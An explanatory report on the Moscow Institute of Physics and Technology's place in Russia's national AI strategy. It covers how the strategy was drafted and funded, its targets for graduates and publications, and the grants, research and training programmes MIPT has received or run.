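# The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in Russia's national AI strategy

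## What is MIPT, and how did Russia's national AI strategy come about?

The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) is a state technical university in Dolgoprudny, a town on the northern edge of Moscow. Russians call it Phystech, or МФТИ after its initials. Russia's National AI Strategy is a plan for developing artificial intelligence up to 2030. President Vladimir Putin approved it by Decree 490 on 10 October 2019 and amended it in February 2024. The 2019 text does not name MIPT or any other university. MIPT's role comes through the budgets and grants that ministries use to carry out the strategy.

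### The university

MIPT began in 1946 as the physics and technology faculty of Moscow State University, and the Soviet government made it a separate institute in 1951. Its founders included Pyotr Kapitsa, Lev Landau and Nikolai Semyonov, who all later won Nobel Prizes. МФТИ (2025), the university's self-assessment for 2024, describes its original purpose as training a research and engineering elite, and the institute took part in the Soviet space and atomic programmes from its first years. The Russian state owns MIPT, and the Ministry of Science and Higher Education appoints its rector. In February 2022 the ministry appointed Dmitry Livanov for a five-year term.

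MIPT's intake is the most selective in Russia. In a 2024 survey of 803 universities, entrants to its state-funded places averaged 98.1 out of 100 in the national school-leaving exam. Including fee-paying students, MIPT averaged 97 and the runner-up, the nuclear university MEPhI, averaged 89.9. MIPT reports a campus of 542,000 square metres and plans for up to 400 postgraduate places. In 2024 it had 2.5 billion rubles for basic research and more than 5 billion for applied work.

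Teaching follows the "Phystech system", which goes back to Kapitsa. MIPT picks the strongest applicants and gives them a heavy grounding in mathematics, science and engineering. From the second or third year, students work on real projects at "base departments", which are part of the MIPT curriculum but are located in research institutes or companies, where specialists from the host organisation teach. Representatives of the hosts also help run the university. MIPT therefore had close ties to outside organisations long before Russia had an AI policy.

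The self-assessment lists AI as one of eight research priorities, alongside Arctic technology, space and quantum computing. МФТИ also sets out a publicity plan to make MIPT known as a key expert in AI and machine learning. When it wrote this in 2025, the university presumably thought the public still associated it with physics.

### From a military roadmap to a bank's draft

The Ministry of Defence issued Russia's first big government plan for AI, a ten-point roadmap, in March 2018, working with the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences. It called for a consortium on AI and big data, a state system of AI training, a national AI centre, a laboratory at a military research campus on the Black Sea, and AI wargames. Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2020) note in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the roadmap gave state bodies the lead and included little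 on partnerships with private firms.

In February 2019 Putin instructed the government to prepare a separate national AI strategy up to 2030. Officials assigned the writing to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned and headed by German Gref, a former economy minister. According to Petrella and colleagues, three companies reportedly contributed: Yandex, the country's largest technology firm; Mail.ru Group, an internet company now called VK; and the oil producer Gazprom Neft.

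In *Sneak Preview*, the analyst Bendett (2019) writes that Putin gave Sberbank the order in May 2019 and received the bank's draft that summer. Bendett thought the draft followed the 2018 roadmap. It made fairly concrete proposals for universities: state money for research centres and laboratories, competitive funding for researchers, and a requirement that universities offer a free second master's degree in AI data analysis.

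The Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), which Putin signed, sets general aims for teaching and research but does not include the free degree. It leaves support for basic science mainly to "existing mechanisms".

Academic scientists appear in Bendett's account as critics of the draft. Researchers at the Academy of Sciences objected that it defined artificial intelligence incorrectly, left "data exchange" unclear and gave imprecise directions for training teachers.

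There is no documented evidence that MIPT helped draft the strategy. Nikolai Markotkin and Elena Chernenko, writing for Carnegie in August 2020, call the making of the strategy "largely corporate" and name the same companies as contributors that Petrella and colleagues do. Neither list includes a university. Individual professors may have advised Sberbank, since it had to find its expertise somewhere, but that is a guess.

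On 22 November 2018, MIPT set up a joint academic council with Moscow State University and the Federal Research Centre "Computer Science and Control", a computing institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Both universities had just won state competitions to host technology centres under the National Technology Initiative programme, MIPT for AI and Moscow State for big data.

The founding agreement, МГУ's *Соглашение о создании Координационно-аналитического Совета «Цифровые интеллектуальные технологии»* (2018), gave the council a modest role exchanging information about the two centres, coordinating their use of staff and equipment, and improving courses. The council could draft proposals on the centres' programmes, but the three parties had to approve them. It had no legal personality and no money, and the computing institute supplied its chairman. The agreement also credits that institute's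 specialists, and the base departments they lead at both universities, with a leading role in teaching and research on AI and big data. It does not mention a national strategy, which Putin ordered three months later.

### How the decree becomes a grant

Five steps lie between the president's signature and a university's bank account.

1. The decree. Putin gave the government until 15 December 2019 to write a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence". He also told it to provide money in every budget from 2020 to 2030 and to report to him each year.
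2. The national programme. The decree placed the project inside Digital Economy, a large spending programme that had grown out of Putin's national goals of May 2018.
3. The federal AI project. The government put its economy ministry in charge, as the Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records. Sberbank again prepared the document, and this time added spending figures and numerical targets. The government approved it only in August 2020.
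4. The competition. Universities and institutes applied to become AI research centres. Six won in October 2021: MIPT, HSE University, ITMO, Innopolis University, the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) and the Academy's Institute for System Programming.
5. The grant. The six received just over 901 million rubles in 2021. The government planned to give them 5.4 billion from the federal budget by 2024, with another 2.5 billion to come from industrial partners. These sums are in HSE's plan for a national AI centre, НИУ ВШЭ's *Концепция Национального центра развития искусственного интеллекта при Правительстве Российской Федерации* (2022).

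At the third step, the project's planned federal funding through 2024 fell from 90.5 billion rubles to 29.4 billion in the approved version. Petrella and colleagues blame the pandemic for the cut. A month after approval, the government was already proposing to spend only 16.5 billion rubles in 2021–2023.

Sberbank had also written a separate AI roadmap under another part of Digital Economy. Its estimated cost was 392 billion rubles in October 2019 and 244 billion by February 2020. Of the later total, the bank offered 112 billion and the federal budget was to supply 91 billion. Markotkin and Chernenko at Carnegie saw "some confusion" between the roadmap and the strategy, which seems fair. MIPT's 2018 AI centre came through neither, because it is older than the strategy.

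### Who coordinates it

Under the 2019 version of the strategy, the coordinator was a government commission on digital development. According to the Ministry of Economic Development, the government created an AI subcommittee under that commission in November 2019, with the economy minister and Gref as co-chairs. The strategy also provided for an association of organisations that develop and use AI, which was to help the government write the action plan and propose amendments, but it gave universities as a group no comparable right. The companies' AI Alliance took on the association's role.

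The routine work of monitoring the strategy went to HSE University in Moscow, formerly the Higher School of Economics, rather than MIPT. In June 2022 a plan for a National Centre for AI Development went before HSE's academic council. The centre was to have 36 staff, drawn from an existing unit at the government's Analytical Centre, and be funded by a federal subsidy. Under HSE's plan, its tasks include calculating the strategy's indicators, monitoring how ministries carry it out, proposing changes to the federal project and gathering information on the leading research centres.

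HSE, itself one of the six grant winners, would house the centre that keeps track of all six. The economy ministry had to approve the centre's director and yearly work plan, which limits how far HSE could use this position to its advantage. Still, HSE was the university most likely to have an inside view of the strategy in those years. It also worked with Sberbank, now known as Sber, on a forecasting study meant to inform the state's unified AI research programme.

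*Operational headquarters*, a page from the national AI portal, describes another body, set up in July 2023 to speed up and check work on the president's AI instructions. The body brings together the officials responsible for digital matters in each federal agency and people from business and academia.

The strategy was due for revision every three years. Putin signed the first revision, Decree 124, on 15 February 2024, more than four years after the strategy was adopted. In 2025 the federal AI project moved from the Digital Economy national project to a new one, Data Economy.

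### The commission and the plan of 2026

According to the law firm KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*, Putin ordered the creation of a body that could set tasks and enforce them. He said the government's existing analytical centre, formally under the digital ministry, lacked the administrative weight to manage the AI industry.

In February 2026 he established a presidential commission on AI. Its first co-chairs were Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, deputy chief of the president's staff. The commission coordinates federal agencies, the central bank and regional governments, and it also has the job of analysing the risks of AI. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) names eight other members:

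- the ministers of defence, finance, economic development and digital development
- the director of the FSB, the domestic security service
- Alexey Dyumin, a presidential aide
- Gref of Sberbank
- Tigran Khudaverdyan, a former Yandex executive

None of the ten people is listed there as representing MIPT or any other university. The list is partial, so someone from MIPT could still be a member.

In March the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, approved the members of a government subcommittee under Grigorenko. With the commission above it and regional bodies below, this completed what KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* calls a three-tier system. On 26 November 2026 Putin replaced Grigorenko as co-chair of the commission with Dmitry Chernyshenko, another deputy prime minister, according to Балакирев's *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ вместо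 Григоренко* (2026). Chernyshenko also took over the subcommittee, according to Life.ru's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026). He had earlier headed the government session that discussed the HSE and Sber forecast, so he has some familiarity with the research side.

The new bodies' main product so far is a national plan for bringing AI into the economy. In early October, Grigorenko promised that it would contain about 170 measures with yearly targets, and said he expected it to be adopted by the end of the month. He told the state news service Vesti that it had to be adopted in 2026 because the government was already drawing up budgets around it (Верпета, 2026, *Григоренко заявил, что нацплан по внедрению ИИ примут до конца месяца*). On 24 November, after the expected adoption date had passed, Mishustin announced that a draft was ready. He described the plan as a practical tool for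 making Russian industries more competitive (Мамров, 2026, *В России подготовили национальный план по внедрению искусственного интеллекта*).

Chernyshenko said in November that the government would soon update the strategy, with an economic effect of 11.2 trillion rubles as its key indicator, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*.

### Do state-owned firms lead the policy?

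Petrella and colleagues argue that Russian AI policy is unusual because state-owned firms, above all Sberbank, lead it rather than the government or private business. They attribute Sberbank's role partly to reputation, since many Russians credit Gref with using technology to modernise a rigid Soviet-era bank. They also give political reasons. The Kremlin trusted Sberbank but distrusted Yandex, and some officials may have wanted to stop the military and the security services from dominating AI investment. Sberbank had its own reasons to accept the role, because more than a fifth of the roadmap's investment would go into its own business.

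The evidence for this is very strong where the drafting is concerned. Sberbank wrote the strategy, the roadmap and the federal project, and its chief executive then co-chaired the subcommittee that coordinated the work. In 2021 a manager from state-controlled Gazprom Neft headed the AI working group of the Digital Economy organisation (Институт развития информационного общества, *Yuri Hohlov joined the working group of ANO "Digital Economy"*, 2021). The evidence for the claim about Yandex is weaker. Yandex helped with the draft and joined the AI Alliance, and Markotkin and Chernenko at Carnegie expected large IT companies in general to be the driving force, without singling out the state-owned ones.

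The budget is harder to reconcile with the argument. The government cut two thirds of the budget for the federal project that Sberbank had designed, and that was the government's decision whether or not the pandemic prompted it. The 2026 commission fits the argument even less well. Two officials chair it, Gref is an ordinary member, and the defence minister and the head of the FSB also sit on it. If keeping the security services at a distance was ever a reason for choosing a bank, it no longer seems to matter much. State-owned firms led in 2019 and 2020, but by 2026 the state had taken back the lead while keeping the firms involved.

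Universities had little say under either arrangement. HSE had the most, through an office that answers to a ministry. MIPT's documented role begins with the October 2021 competition, in which it applied for funding on terms that a bank and a ministry had already written.

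## What does the strategy expect universities to deliver?

The National AI Strategy gives universities two jobs, research and training. The 2019 text sets no numerical targets for either. The government set yearly targets in August 2020, when it approved the federal AI project, and Putin added some figures to the strategy itself in February 2024. On paper, Russia has since beaten most of these targets, partly because some were low and partly because the results can be counted in more than one way.

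### Research duties in the 2019 text

Paragraphs 29 to 33 cover research. CSET's *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, renders the main aim of basic research as "fundamentally new scientific results", including strong AI. An earlier paragraph describes strong AI as a system that can solve varied problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. It also warns that such a system could have harmful social effects. The strategy sets three priorities for basic research:

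- algorithms that imitate biological decision-making, including collective systems such as a bee swarm or an ant hill
- systems that teach themselves and adapt to new objectives
- systems that break difficult tasks into parts and look for solutions on their own

The list dates from just before large language models took over the field, and it shows.

The strategy calls for the state to give AI research long-term support, open computing resources and datasets to scientists, and fund interdisciplinary projects in different industries. The state should also encourage exchanges with foreign specialists and find ways to judge researchers other than by their publications. The goal for 2024 was a "significant increase" in articles and citations, in registered intellectual property, and in the number of applied solutions in use.

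### Training duties in the 2019 text

Under paragraphs 45 to 47, schools and universities are to add AI modules covering mathematics, programming, data analysis and machine learning at every level of education. The state is to hold more student competitions. It is also to offer competitive pay and simpler rules on work permits and citizenship to recruit leading specialists from abroad, including Russians who have left.

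The strategy called for the number of people with AI skills to grow significantly by 2024. By 2030, Russia must have world-class programmes and no shortage of specialists, and its universities must hold leading positions in areas of AI.

These goals are so vague that it would be hard to fail them. A significant increase could be 10% or tenfold, and "leading positions" refers to no particular ranking. CSET's introduction to the translation calls the goals "qualitative". The strategy also makes no particular institution responsible for them. Paragraph 52 lists scientific and educational organisations among a dozen kinds of body that are to act together. The strategy left the indicators and their target values for 2024 and 2030 to a later action plan.

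### The first numbers

The federal AI project's passport (2020), the official document that sets the project's targets and names its managers, includes numerical targets for universities. Russian specialists were to publish 90 papers at A* conferences in 2024, up from 33 in 2019. The number of AI specialists completing a degree or further training each year was to rise from 650 to 4,241.

The passport also sets collective targets for the six AI research centres, including MIPT's. Between 2021 and 2024 they were to publish 90 articles in top-quartile journals and 90 A* papers, maintain at least six software frameworks, and run 24 courses of lectures and seminars. They were also to employ at least 30 postgraduates and bring in at least six industrial partners. Their target for 2024 was 36 A* papers, two fifths of the national target.

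The teaching targets were at least 10 new bachelor's programmes, 40 master's programmes and 3,360 retrained lecturers. Universities went well beyond them. In her slides *Политика и управление в области ИИ в высшем образовании и науке*, Anastasia Saprykina, who heads a National Technology Initiative unit, reports 36 bachelor's and 86 master's programmes, 8,235 students admitted and 4,148 lecturers retrained by June 2024. Sixteen universities won grants to develop the programmes, and 88 regional partners joined them. The budget for 2021–2024 was 603 million rubles, a small sum for 104 universities.

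### What the 2024 update changed

Decree 124 made around 40 pages of amendments and additions, according to the state news agency TASS. DataGuidance's *Russia* lists new definitions of "dataset", "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model" and "strong artificial intelligence", though the 2019 text already defined a dataset and described strong AI in passing.

The research duties moved towards large models. Putin had announced this in November 2023, when he said the new edition was "first of all" about broader research in generative AI and large language models (Interfax, *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*). Under the resulting provisions, described in Osadchuk's *On the Main Trends for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), the state is to support work on large foundation models and new architectures for them, fund existing AI research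 centres and create more. It is also to pay for science that uses AI as a tool, as well as science about AI. Osadchuk defines a large foundation model as one that has at least a billion parameters and can do many different tasks. A billion parameters was small by 2024, so a university laboratory could build a model that met the definition without a huge budget.

The update also calls for universities to produce 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,000 in 2022. That is roughly a fivefold rise and requires growth of about 23% a year. At that rate, there would be about 4,500 graduates in 2024, 5,600 in 2025 and 6,800 in 2026.

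Universities are now also expected to use AI themselves. A presentation by FRC CSC (2026), the Academy's computing institute, notes that in April 2026 Putin told the government to make AI use universal in all fields, including education, by 2030.

### Counting graduates

Reported graduate numbers are far above the 23% path. For *Employment of Graduates of Educational Programs in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, Averyanov, Gurtov and Stepus (2025) surveyed 191 universities and found 14,300 graduates of AI programmes in 2023 and 20,800 in 2024, with 28,600 planned for 2025. If the decree's 2030 target refers to these graduates, Russia passed it six years early.

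The figures of 3,000 and 14,300 almost certainly cover different kinds of graduates. A bachelor's degree takes four years and a master's two, so a real rise of that size in one year is hard to believe. The survey let each university decide which of its programmes counted as AI. The full-time class of 2024 included 631 people in economics and management, on programmes such as one in the digital economy of agriculture, as well as some in physical education.

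Part of the confusion may come from the way Russia organises AI training. HSE's *Подготовка высококвалифицированных кадров в области искусственного интеллекта* (2024) separates AI degrees, where students learn to develop the technology, from other degrees that include a module called "Artificial Intelligence Systems". Averyanov and colleagues asked only about specialised programmes, but they accept that some universities may have filled in the form wrongly.

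Far fewer graduates go on to work in AI, about 6,600 of the 20,800 by the paper's estimate. Some 29% of full-time graduates stayed in education, and many of the rest found jobs outside AI. "AI jobs" is also a loose category. The most common job titles were programmer and engineer, and only 74 of the 3,759 graduates with a known post were data scientists. Still, 6,600 is more than the 4,500 that steady growth toward the 2030 target would need in 2024, so the target looks reachable even if only graduates who work in AI are counted.

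The science minister, Valery Falkov, does not seem to think that Russia has reached it. In September 2025 he described training at least 15,000 AI developers, by which he meant people with a deep knowledge of mathematics, as a task still to be done (www1.ru, 2025). Biologists, lawyers and journalists would learn to use AI through modules, which he said the ministry had added to all degree programmes. If he is right, universities have carried out that part of the 2019 text, at least formally.

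### Counting papers

The Ministry of Science and Higher Education (Minobrnauki) published its results for the last two years of the first federal AI project in two short notices, *В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения* and *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*.

| Measure | 2023 plan | 2023 result | 2024 plan | 2024 result |
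| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-quartile journal articles | 60 | 77 (Web of Science), 137 (Scopus) | 90 | 165 |
| A* conference papers | 60 | 83 | 90 | 111 |
| National h-index in AI | 53 | 84 (Web of Science), 76 (Scopus) | 56 | 78 |

Russia beat every target in both years, but the three measures deserve different amounts of trust.

The journal count covers articles in the most cited quarter of journals. Because the ranking applies to the journal, a weak article in a strong journal counts in full. Much of the best machine learning research appears at conferences and is not counted. The result also depends heavily on the database used. In 2023 Russia exceeded the plan by 28% in Web of Science and by 128% in Scopus, two commercial indexes of scientific literature.

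The h-index is the least useful of the three. A country has an h-index of 78 if 78 of its papers have at least 78 citations each. Old papers keep collecting citations, so the figure normally only goes up and is a poor measure of work from the past year or two. The 2024 target of 56 was far below the 2023 result in either database, so whoever set it either had a different method in mind or expected very little.

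A* papers are the best of these measures because the top conferences reject most submissions, but it is hard to decide what counts as A*. The *Research* page of the National portal in the field of AI gives a total of 451 papers by Russian scientists at A* conferences in 2021–2023. The plan for those three years was 144, and the ministry counted 83 for 2023. If both counts were right, Russians would have published 368 papers in 2021 and 2022, and the number would then have fallen sharply without any official mentioning it. It is much more likely that the portal used a longer list of conferences or authors.

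Universities apply the A* label generously too. ITMO's *Лучшие научные публикации и доклады* puts AAAI, one of the main general AI conferences, in the A* category, along with ICASSP, on signal processing, and CEC, on evolutionary computation. Many researchers would rank AAAI well above CEC.

Co-authorship also complicates counting papers. HSE's *Публикации на конференциях A\* по тематике искусственного интеллекта* includes a nine-author 2024 paper on compressing language models. The first author, Tim Dettmers, works in the United States, and others work in Switzerland and Austria. The research is good and Russians did part of it, but a simple count gives it the same weight as a paper written entirely in Moscow.

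The 2024 update reportedly also includes a target of at least 450 A* papers by 2030, but it is unclear whether this means 450 a year or 450 in total. If the portal's figure is right, Russia had already reached that total before Putin signed the decree. A yearly target seems more plausible, since 450 would be four times the ministry's result for 2024.

All three measures are about publications, although the 2019 strategy called for other ways of judging researchers.

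### What became of strong AI

No indicator tracks progress towards strong AI. The 2019 text made strong AI an aim of basic research. According to Osadchuk, the updated strategy aims to form the conditions for its creation, which is a more cautious commitment. He calls strong AI an ideal that remains out of reach.

The passport nevertheless required research centres in "strong" AI, and ITMO has one called "Strong AI in Industry". Osadchuk's examples of its work include counting windows and advertisements on buildings with computer vision, speeding up calculations of the properties of oil and gas reservoirs, and completing the equations behind digital twins, which are computer models of real systems. This work may be valuable, but none of it is strong AI by the strategy's own definition, and in practice the term seems to be used as a funding category.

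### Metrics, money and responsibility

The obvious criticisms of the 2019 strategy are that it had no metrics, no budget and no clear owner. The lack of metrics has mostly been fixed. The target of 15,500 graduates has a baseline and a deadline, and it is set by presidential decree, so officials cannot quietly drop it. But it is loosely defined, and the total can vary several times over depending on what a university calls an AI programme. A survey of companies and government bodies to supply data for the wider indicators started only on 19 August 2024, six months after the decree, according to HSE's national AI centre.

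The 2019 text lists possible sources of funding, from the federal budget to private investors, but gives no sum. The *National strategy* page of the National portal in the field of AI puts the federal project's budget at 24.1 billion rubles from the state and 5.1 billion from other sources. The 603 million rubles for university programmes equals about 2.5% of the state's part. Universities also get money through the research centres, but teaching, where the strategy now has its clearest target, cost little.

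Responsibility is clearer than it was, but it does not extend below the ministries. The passport names a deputy prime minister as curator and a deputy economy minister as project head, and it requires the science ministry to report every year on research and teaching. OECD's *National Strategy for AI Development*, an entry in an international policy database, lists an action plan, a dedicated budget and a monitoring body for Russia. A university is responsible only for what is in its grant agreement, and the strategy does not make rectors answerable for the national target of 15,500 graduates in 2030.

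### People and chips

Estimates of the shortage of specialists differ widely. Averyanov and colleagues cite experts who put it at 20,000 people in 2024. They use their own model to estimate that 43,800 additional specialists were needed that year, and that graduates, retrained workers and the self-taught covered 43.9% of that need. That share seems too high, because it counts all 11,900 graduates who found work, including those who took jobs outside AI. Counting only the 6,600 who went into AI lowers it to about 32%.

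Teachers are also scarce and new programmes are expensive, according to Saprykina's slides. The slides propose that the ministry, the AI Alliance and four leading centres, including MIPT, review the programmes every year.

Graduates count toward the target when they receive their diplomas, so emigration could undermine the target without changing the reported figure. The survey's main categories for what graduates do next are further study, military service, parental leave and employment, so it gives no separate figure for those who emigrate. *Искусственный интеллект в России* (Gokhberg et al., 2025), an HSE monitoring study, describes growing competition between countries for talent, as well as limits on imports of components and on international cooperation.

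Chips are the harder constraint for research. The 2019 strategy called for Russian microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones by 2024, but TASS reports that the update lists a lack of computing capacity among the country's new challenges and cites restrictions by "unfriendly" states on access to AI technology. Digital Watch's *Russia aims for AI leadership by 2030* reports that Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank praised Russian developers for coping with the sanctions. It also notes that Russia trails the United States and China.

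Universities could meet their numerical targets even with a shortage of chips. Lecturers can teach machine learning on modest hardware, and good conferences can accept papers on compressing a model or on a small forecasting network. But to train large foundation models, universities depend on whoever owns the necessary computers.

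## What has MIPT received and produced under the federal AI project?

MIPT has won two grants under the federal AI project, one of up to 1 billion rubles in 2021 and one of 676 million in 2025. The first went to a centre that built a software platform for voice assistants, robots and driverless vehicles. The centre also lists papers at leading machine learning conferences among its results. Most of the figures on results come from MIPT itself.

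### The NTI centre

In December 2017, almost two years before the strategy, the government picked MIPT to host a state AI centre (Bendett, 2019, *Russia's National AI Center Is Taking Shape*). Its funding came through the National Technology Initiative (NTI), a state programme for new technology industries. Officials hoped that a strong centre at a leading university would persuade young engineers to stay in Russia.

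The NTI centre opened on 31 January 2018. Its own slides list more than 300 staff, 25 projects, an 11,000-square-metre building and 2018 income of 457 million rubles. More than 30 organisations joined its consortium, including Sberbank, Russian Railways, HSE and the air-defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey.

The centre also had 48 Nvidia V100 chips, which was good equipment for a university in 2018, when the V100 was among the best chips available for training neural networks. They would be enough to train a model with a billion parameters, the size at which a model counts as "large" under the updated strategy, but leading AI companies now use many thousands of newer chips.

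One early project developed sensors and software for drones that survey land and water. Another, TopicNet, sorted contact-centre conversations and bank customers' purchases by theme. A third worked on chips modelled on the brain, and its partners included two German research institutes, Forschungszentrum Jülich and the Max Planck Institute of Biophysics.

The centre had other foreign ties. In June 2019 an MIPT team won $250,000 from Amazon to continue in the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams to build chatbots that can hold a general conversation. In August the centre agreed to work with the Chinese company Huawei on AI. Bendett saw the Amazon grant as recognition of Russian talent. He also thought there were signs that foreign technology firms were coming to Russia instead of luring its engineers away, a view few people would have held after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine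 in 2022.

The centre still had its NTI status at the end of 2024. МФТИ reports that it launched four projects that November, all due for completion by the end of 2025:

- scheduling software for large groups of vehicles, including trains
- crewless boats and sonar buoys that watch an area of water and counter threats there
- drones that take off from ships to scout sea ice, with the nuclear icebreaker operator Atomflot as the main customer
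- a program for planning seismic surveys at sea, whose prototype gave results close to those of a British equivalent

These projects belong to a separate state roadmap for AI, so they are not results of the research-centre grants.

### The 2021 grant

The first wave of the federal AI project's competition drew 36 applicants. Six won, and each could receive up to 1 billion rubles through 2024, according to ICT.Moscow's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021). A group of 16 experts under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko chose the winners. If the six had split the planned 5.4 billion rubles equally, each would have received 900 million, so MIPT probably received about that much.

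Skoltech's *Russian Government Announces Competitive Selection of AI Research Centers* (2021) sets out rules that pushed the winners towards developing products. Every applicant needed an industrial partner, which would decide the centre's focus and pay for the relevant research. The Ministry of Economic Development defined the end product as software, or hardware with software, at a high level of technical maturity.

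MIPT's partner was Sberbank, and the two had already built iPavlov, a conversational AI platform, between 2017 and 2020. The university created a Research Centre for Applied AI Systems to carry out the new programme, with online shopping as one of the main intended uses. Kondratyev, Pivovarov, Gorbachev and colleagues describe its first year in *Перспективы применения искусственного интеллекта в прикладных бизнес-задачах* (2022). Most of them worked at the centre or elsewhere in MIPT, so this is an insider's account.

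The section on language mostly surveys other people's research on how chatbots can recognise emotion, keep a consistent personality and steer a conversation. The centre's own approach to steering combined explicit goals, which keep the system predictable, with probabilistic models that help it cope with unexpected topics.

The work on driverless vehicles was further along. The team was developing a program that uses camera images to build a map of an unknown area while locating the vehicle on it. They based it on two open-source systems. One finds the same distinctive points in successive images and calculates how the camera moved. The other uses deep learning throughout and produces a dense three-dimensional map. By autumn 2022, the team had an intermediate version of the algorithms and a mock-up of the camera unit.

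MIPT registered a program and a device design from this work on 27 December 2021, less than three months after winning the grant, so some of the work must have started earlier with other funding.

### The papers

The centre planned four papers at A* conferences in 2022 and expected five. Kondratyev and colleagues list two at NeurIPS, one at ICML and two at AISTATS. Almost every ranking puts NeurIPS and ICML in the top class, but AISTATS, a respected conference on AI and statistics, usually ranks one class lower. Without the AISTATS papers, the centre would have been one paper short of its target. The grant also contributed little to those two papers, because AISTATS took submissions in October 2021, the month MIPT won the grant.

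One of the AISTATS papers shows what kind of research this is. It deals with problems in which two sides pull against each other, as when one neural network generates fake pictures and another tries to detect them. Ordinary training can go round in circles, because each side's improvement undoes the other's. The extragradient method avoids this by looking one step ahead. If *x* is the current state of both sides and *F*(*x*) is the direction of change, each round has two steps:

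1. Take a trial step to *y* = *x* − *γF*(*x*), where *γ* is the step size.
2. Go back to *x* and take the real step with the direction found at the trial point: *x*_new = *x* − *γF*(*y*).

*F* is zero at a solution. The paper proved that, for a broad class of problems called monotone, the squared size of *F* at the last point is at most a constant divided by *K* after *K* rounds. Halving the size of *F* therefore takes about four times as many rounds. According to Kondratyev and colleagues, this was the first proof of that rate for the last point, the one people normally use. The researchers found parts of the proof with a computer.

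Another paper, at ICML, described a method for strangers to train a model together over a network even if some of them send false data. The extra communication this method needs does not grow with the size of the model.

These are solid results in optimisation theory, a traditional strength of Russian mathematics, but they have little to do with shopping assistants or driverless cars. The grant seems to have supported both an engineering project for the industrial partner and a separate group of mathematicians who could supply the required papers.

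### The platform and the robots

The engineering project finished in 2024. MIPT reports that the centre carried out its whole programme, completed all parts of its platform and tried it on a test range, on the university campus and in a working distribution centre of the grocery chain VkusVill. After acceptance tests, the university rated the platform at readiness level 7 under the Russian standard and declared it ready for permanent use.

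That is better than many research grants achieve, but it is MIPT's own assessment. The warehouse was also not a fully independent test site, because VkusVill's founder, Andrey Krivenko, was advising MIPT's rector on technological entrepreneurship by 2025. Sales or a list of regular users would be better evidence. So far, MIPT has spoken of using the platform for commissioned research and new products.

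The same centre works on humanoid robots. In 2022 it had a design concept and a set of control algorithms, which it had tested on a robot dog that could walk over uneven ground and keep its balance when pushed. By 2024 the centre had a test range and a digital platform for designing and training humanoid robots, which MIPT believes is the only one in Russia. In its annual report for 2024, MIPT credits support from Sber and the government's Analytical Center, which ran the 2021 competition, so this result is fairly easy to trace to the federal AI project.

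MIPT's robot football team trains on the range. In 2024 the university also prepared a team from Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi for the world championship in the Netherlands, where the Khalifa team lost the final to a Japanese team in extra time.

### The 2025 grant

MIPT won funding again in the third wave, in June 2025. Each of the seven winners was to receive about 301 million rubles in 2025 and 375 million in 2026, and industrial partners had to supply at least 30% of the budget each year, according to Skoltech (2025). If that budget includes both the grant and the partners' money, MIPT's partners must contribute at least 290 million rubles over the two years.

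The annual grant is larger than in the first wave but small for MIPT. The 2026 payment equals about 5% of the 7.3 billion rubles in research and development that the university reported for 2024.

The third wave favours basic research more than the first did. SAPFIR, the Skolkovo Foundation office that coordinates the programme, lists five themes in its 2026 slides: mathematics and learning algorithms, generative models, safety and explainability, systems of AI agents, and elements of strong AI. MIPT's earlier papers fit the first theme and its robotics fits the fourth. MIPT's own programme probably draws on both, though that is a guess.

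Researchers from MIPT and AIRI, a Moscow AI institute, developed an algorithm that can plan collision-free routes for a million robots at once, as CNews (2026) reports in *В МФТИ научили нейросеть управлять движением миллиона роботов*. With that many robots, classical methods either need enormous computing power or produce noticeably worse routes. The researchers improved a trained neural network through active fine-tuning, which trains it further on examples chosen for what it still has to learn. They published the work at IROS 2025, a robotics conference that closed to submissions months before MIPT won its third-wave grant in 2025. That grant therefore almost certainly did not pay for the original research, though other federal money may have helped.

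### The Institute of AI

MIPT opened an Institute of Artificial Intelligence in 2024. It employs 300 people, and its director, Azamat Zhilokov, forecast revenue of about 1.5 billion rubles for 2025, according to KBSU's *How AI is Changing Education, Science, and Business* (2025), a report on a seminar at a university in the North Caucasus. That would be more than three times the NTI centre's 2018 income, without adjusting for inflation. The third-wave grant for 2025 would make up a fifth of the forecast revenue if all of it went to the institute.

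Krivenko told the seminar that the institute is, in a sense, a business, and that universities need entrepreneurs as well as scientists. Zhilokov treats revenue as a sign of demand from companies and the state. That is reasonable, but revenue is weak evidence of the quality of the science, and state customers may have other reasons to buy from a state university.

### Training specialists

The Ministry of Digital Development has chosen MIPT as one of six centres that will train highly qualified AI specialists from 2025 to 2030, KBSU reports. MIPT has set up an education centre for these "top-level" programmes and an office to run them. In 2024 it also designed AI360, a degree in advanced AI methods, with Yandex and Sberbank.

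In September 2026 MIPT started a course for doctoral students on using AI in research. The course runs online for 15 weeks, with 30 hours of lectures and 14 of seminars, according to the Moskva news agency, which cited the university's press service. Students first learn to use AI for literature searches, code and mathematical proofs, and to check its output. They then connect an AI system to databases and their own notes, and use AI agents to draft a paper. The last part covers examples from fields such as climate science and the oil industry.

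MIPT says more than 60 students joined the course, which it considers a sign of high demand. That is roughly one in twenty of the 1,122 doctoral students it had at the end of 2024. The course teaches scientists to use AI rather than develop it, so it will add few AI researchers.

MIPT's clearest teaching link to the federal AI project is at school level. The education ministry commissioned MIPT to run a free AI course for schoolteachers using project funds. In November 2024, the university also held the final of a national school AI olympiad that more than 18,000 pupils had entered.

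### MIPT and its competitors

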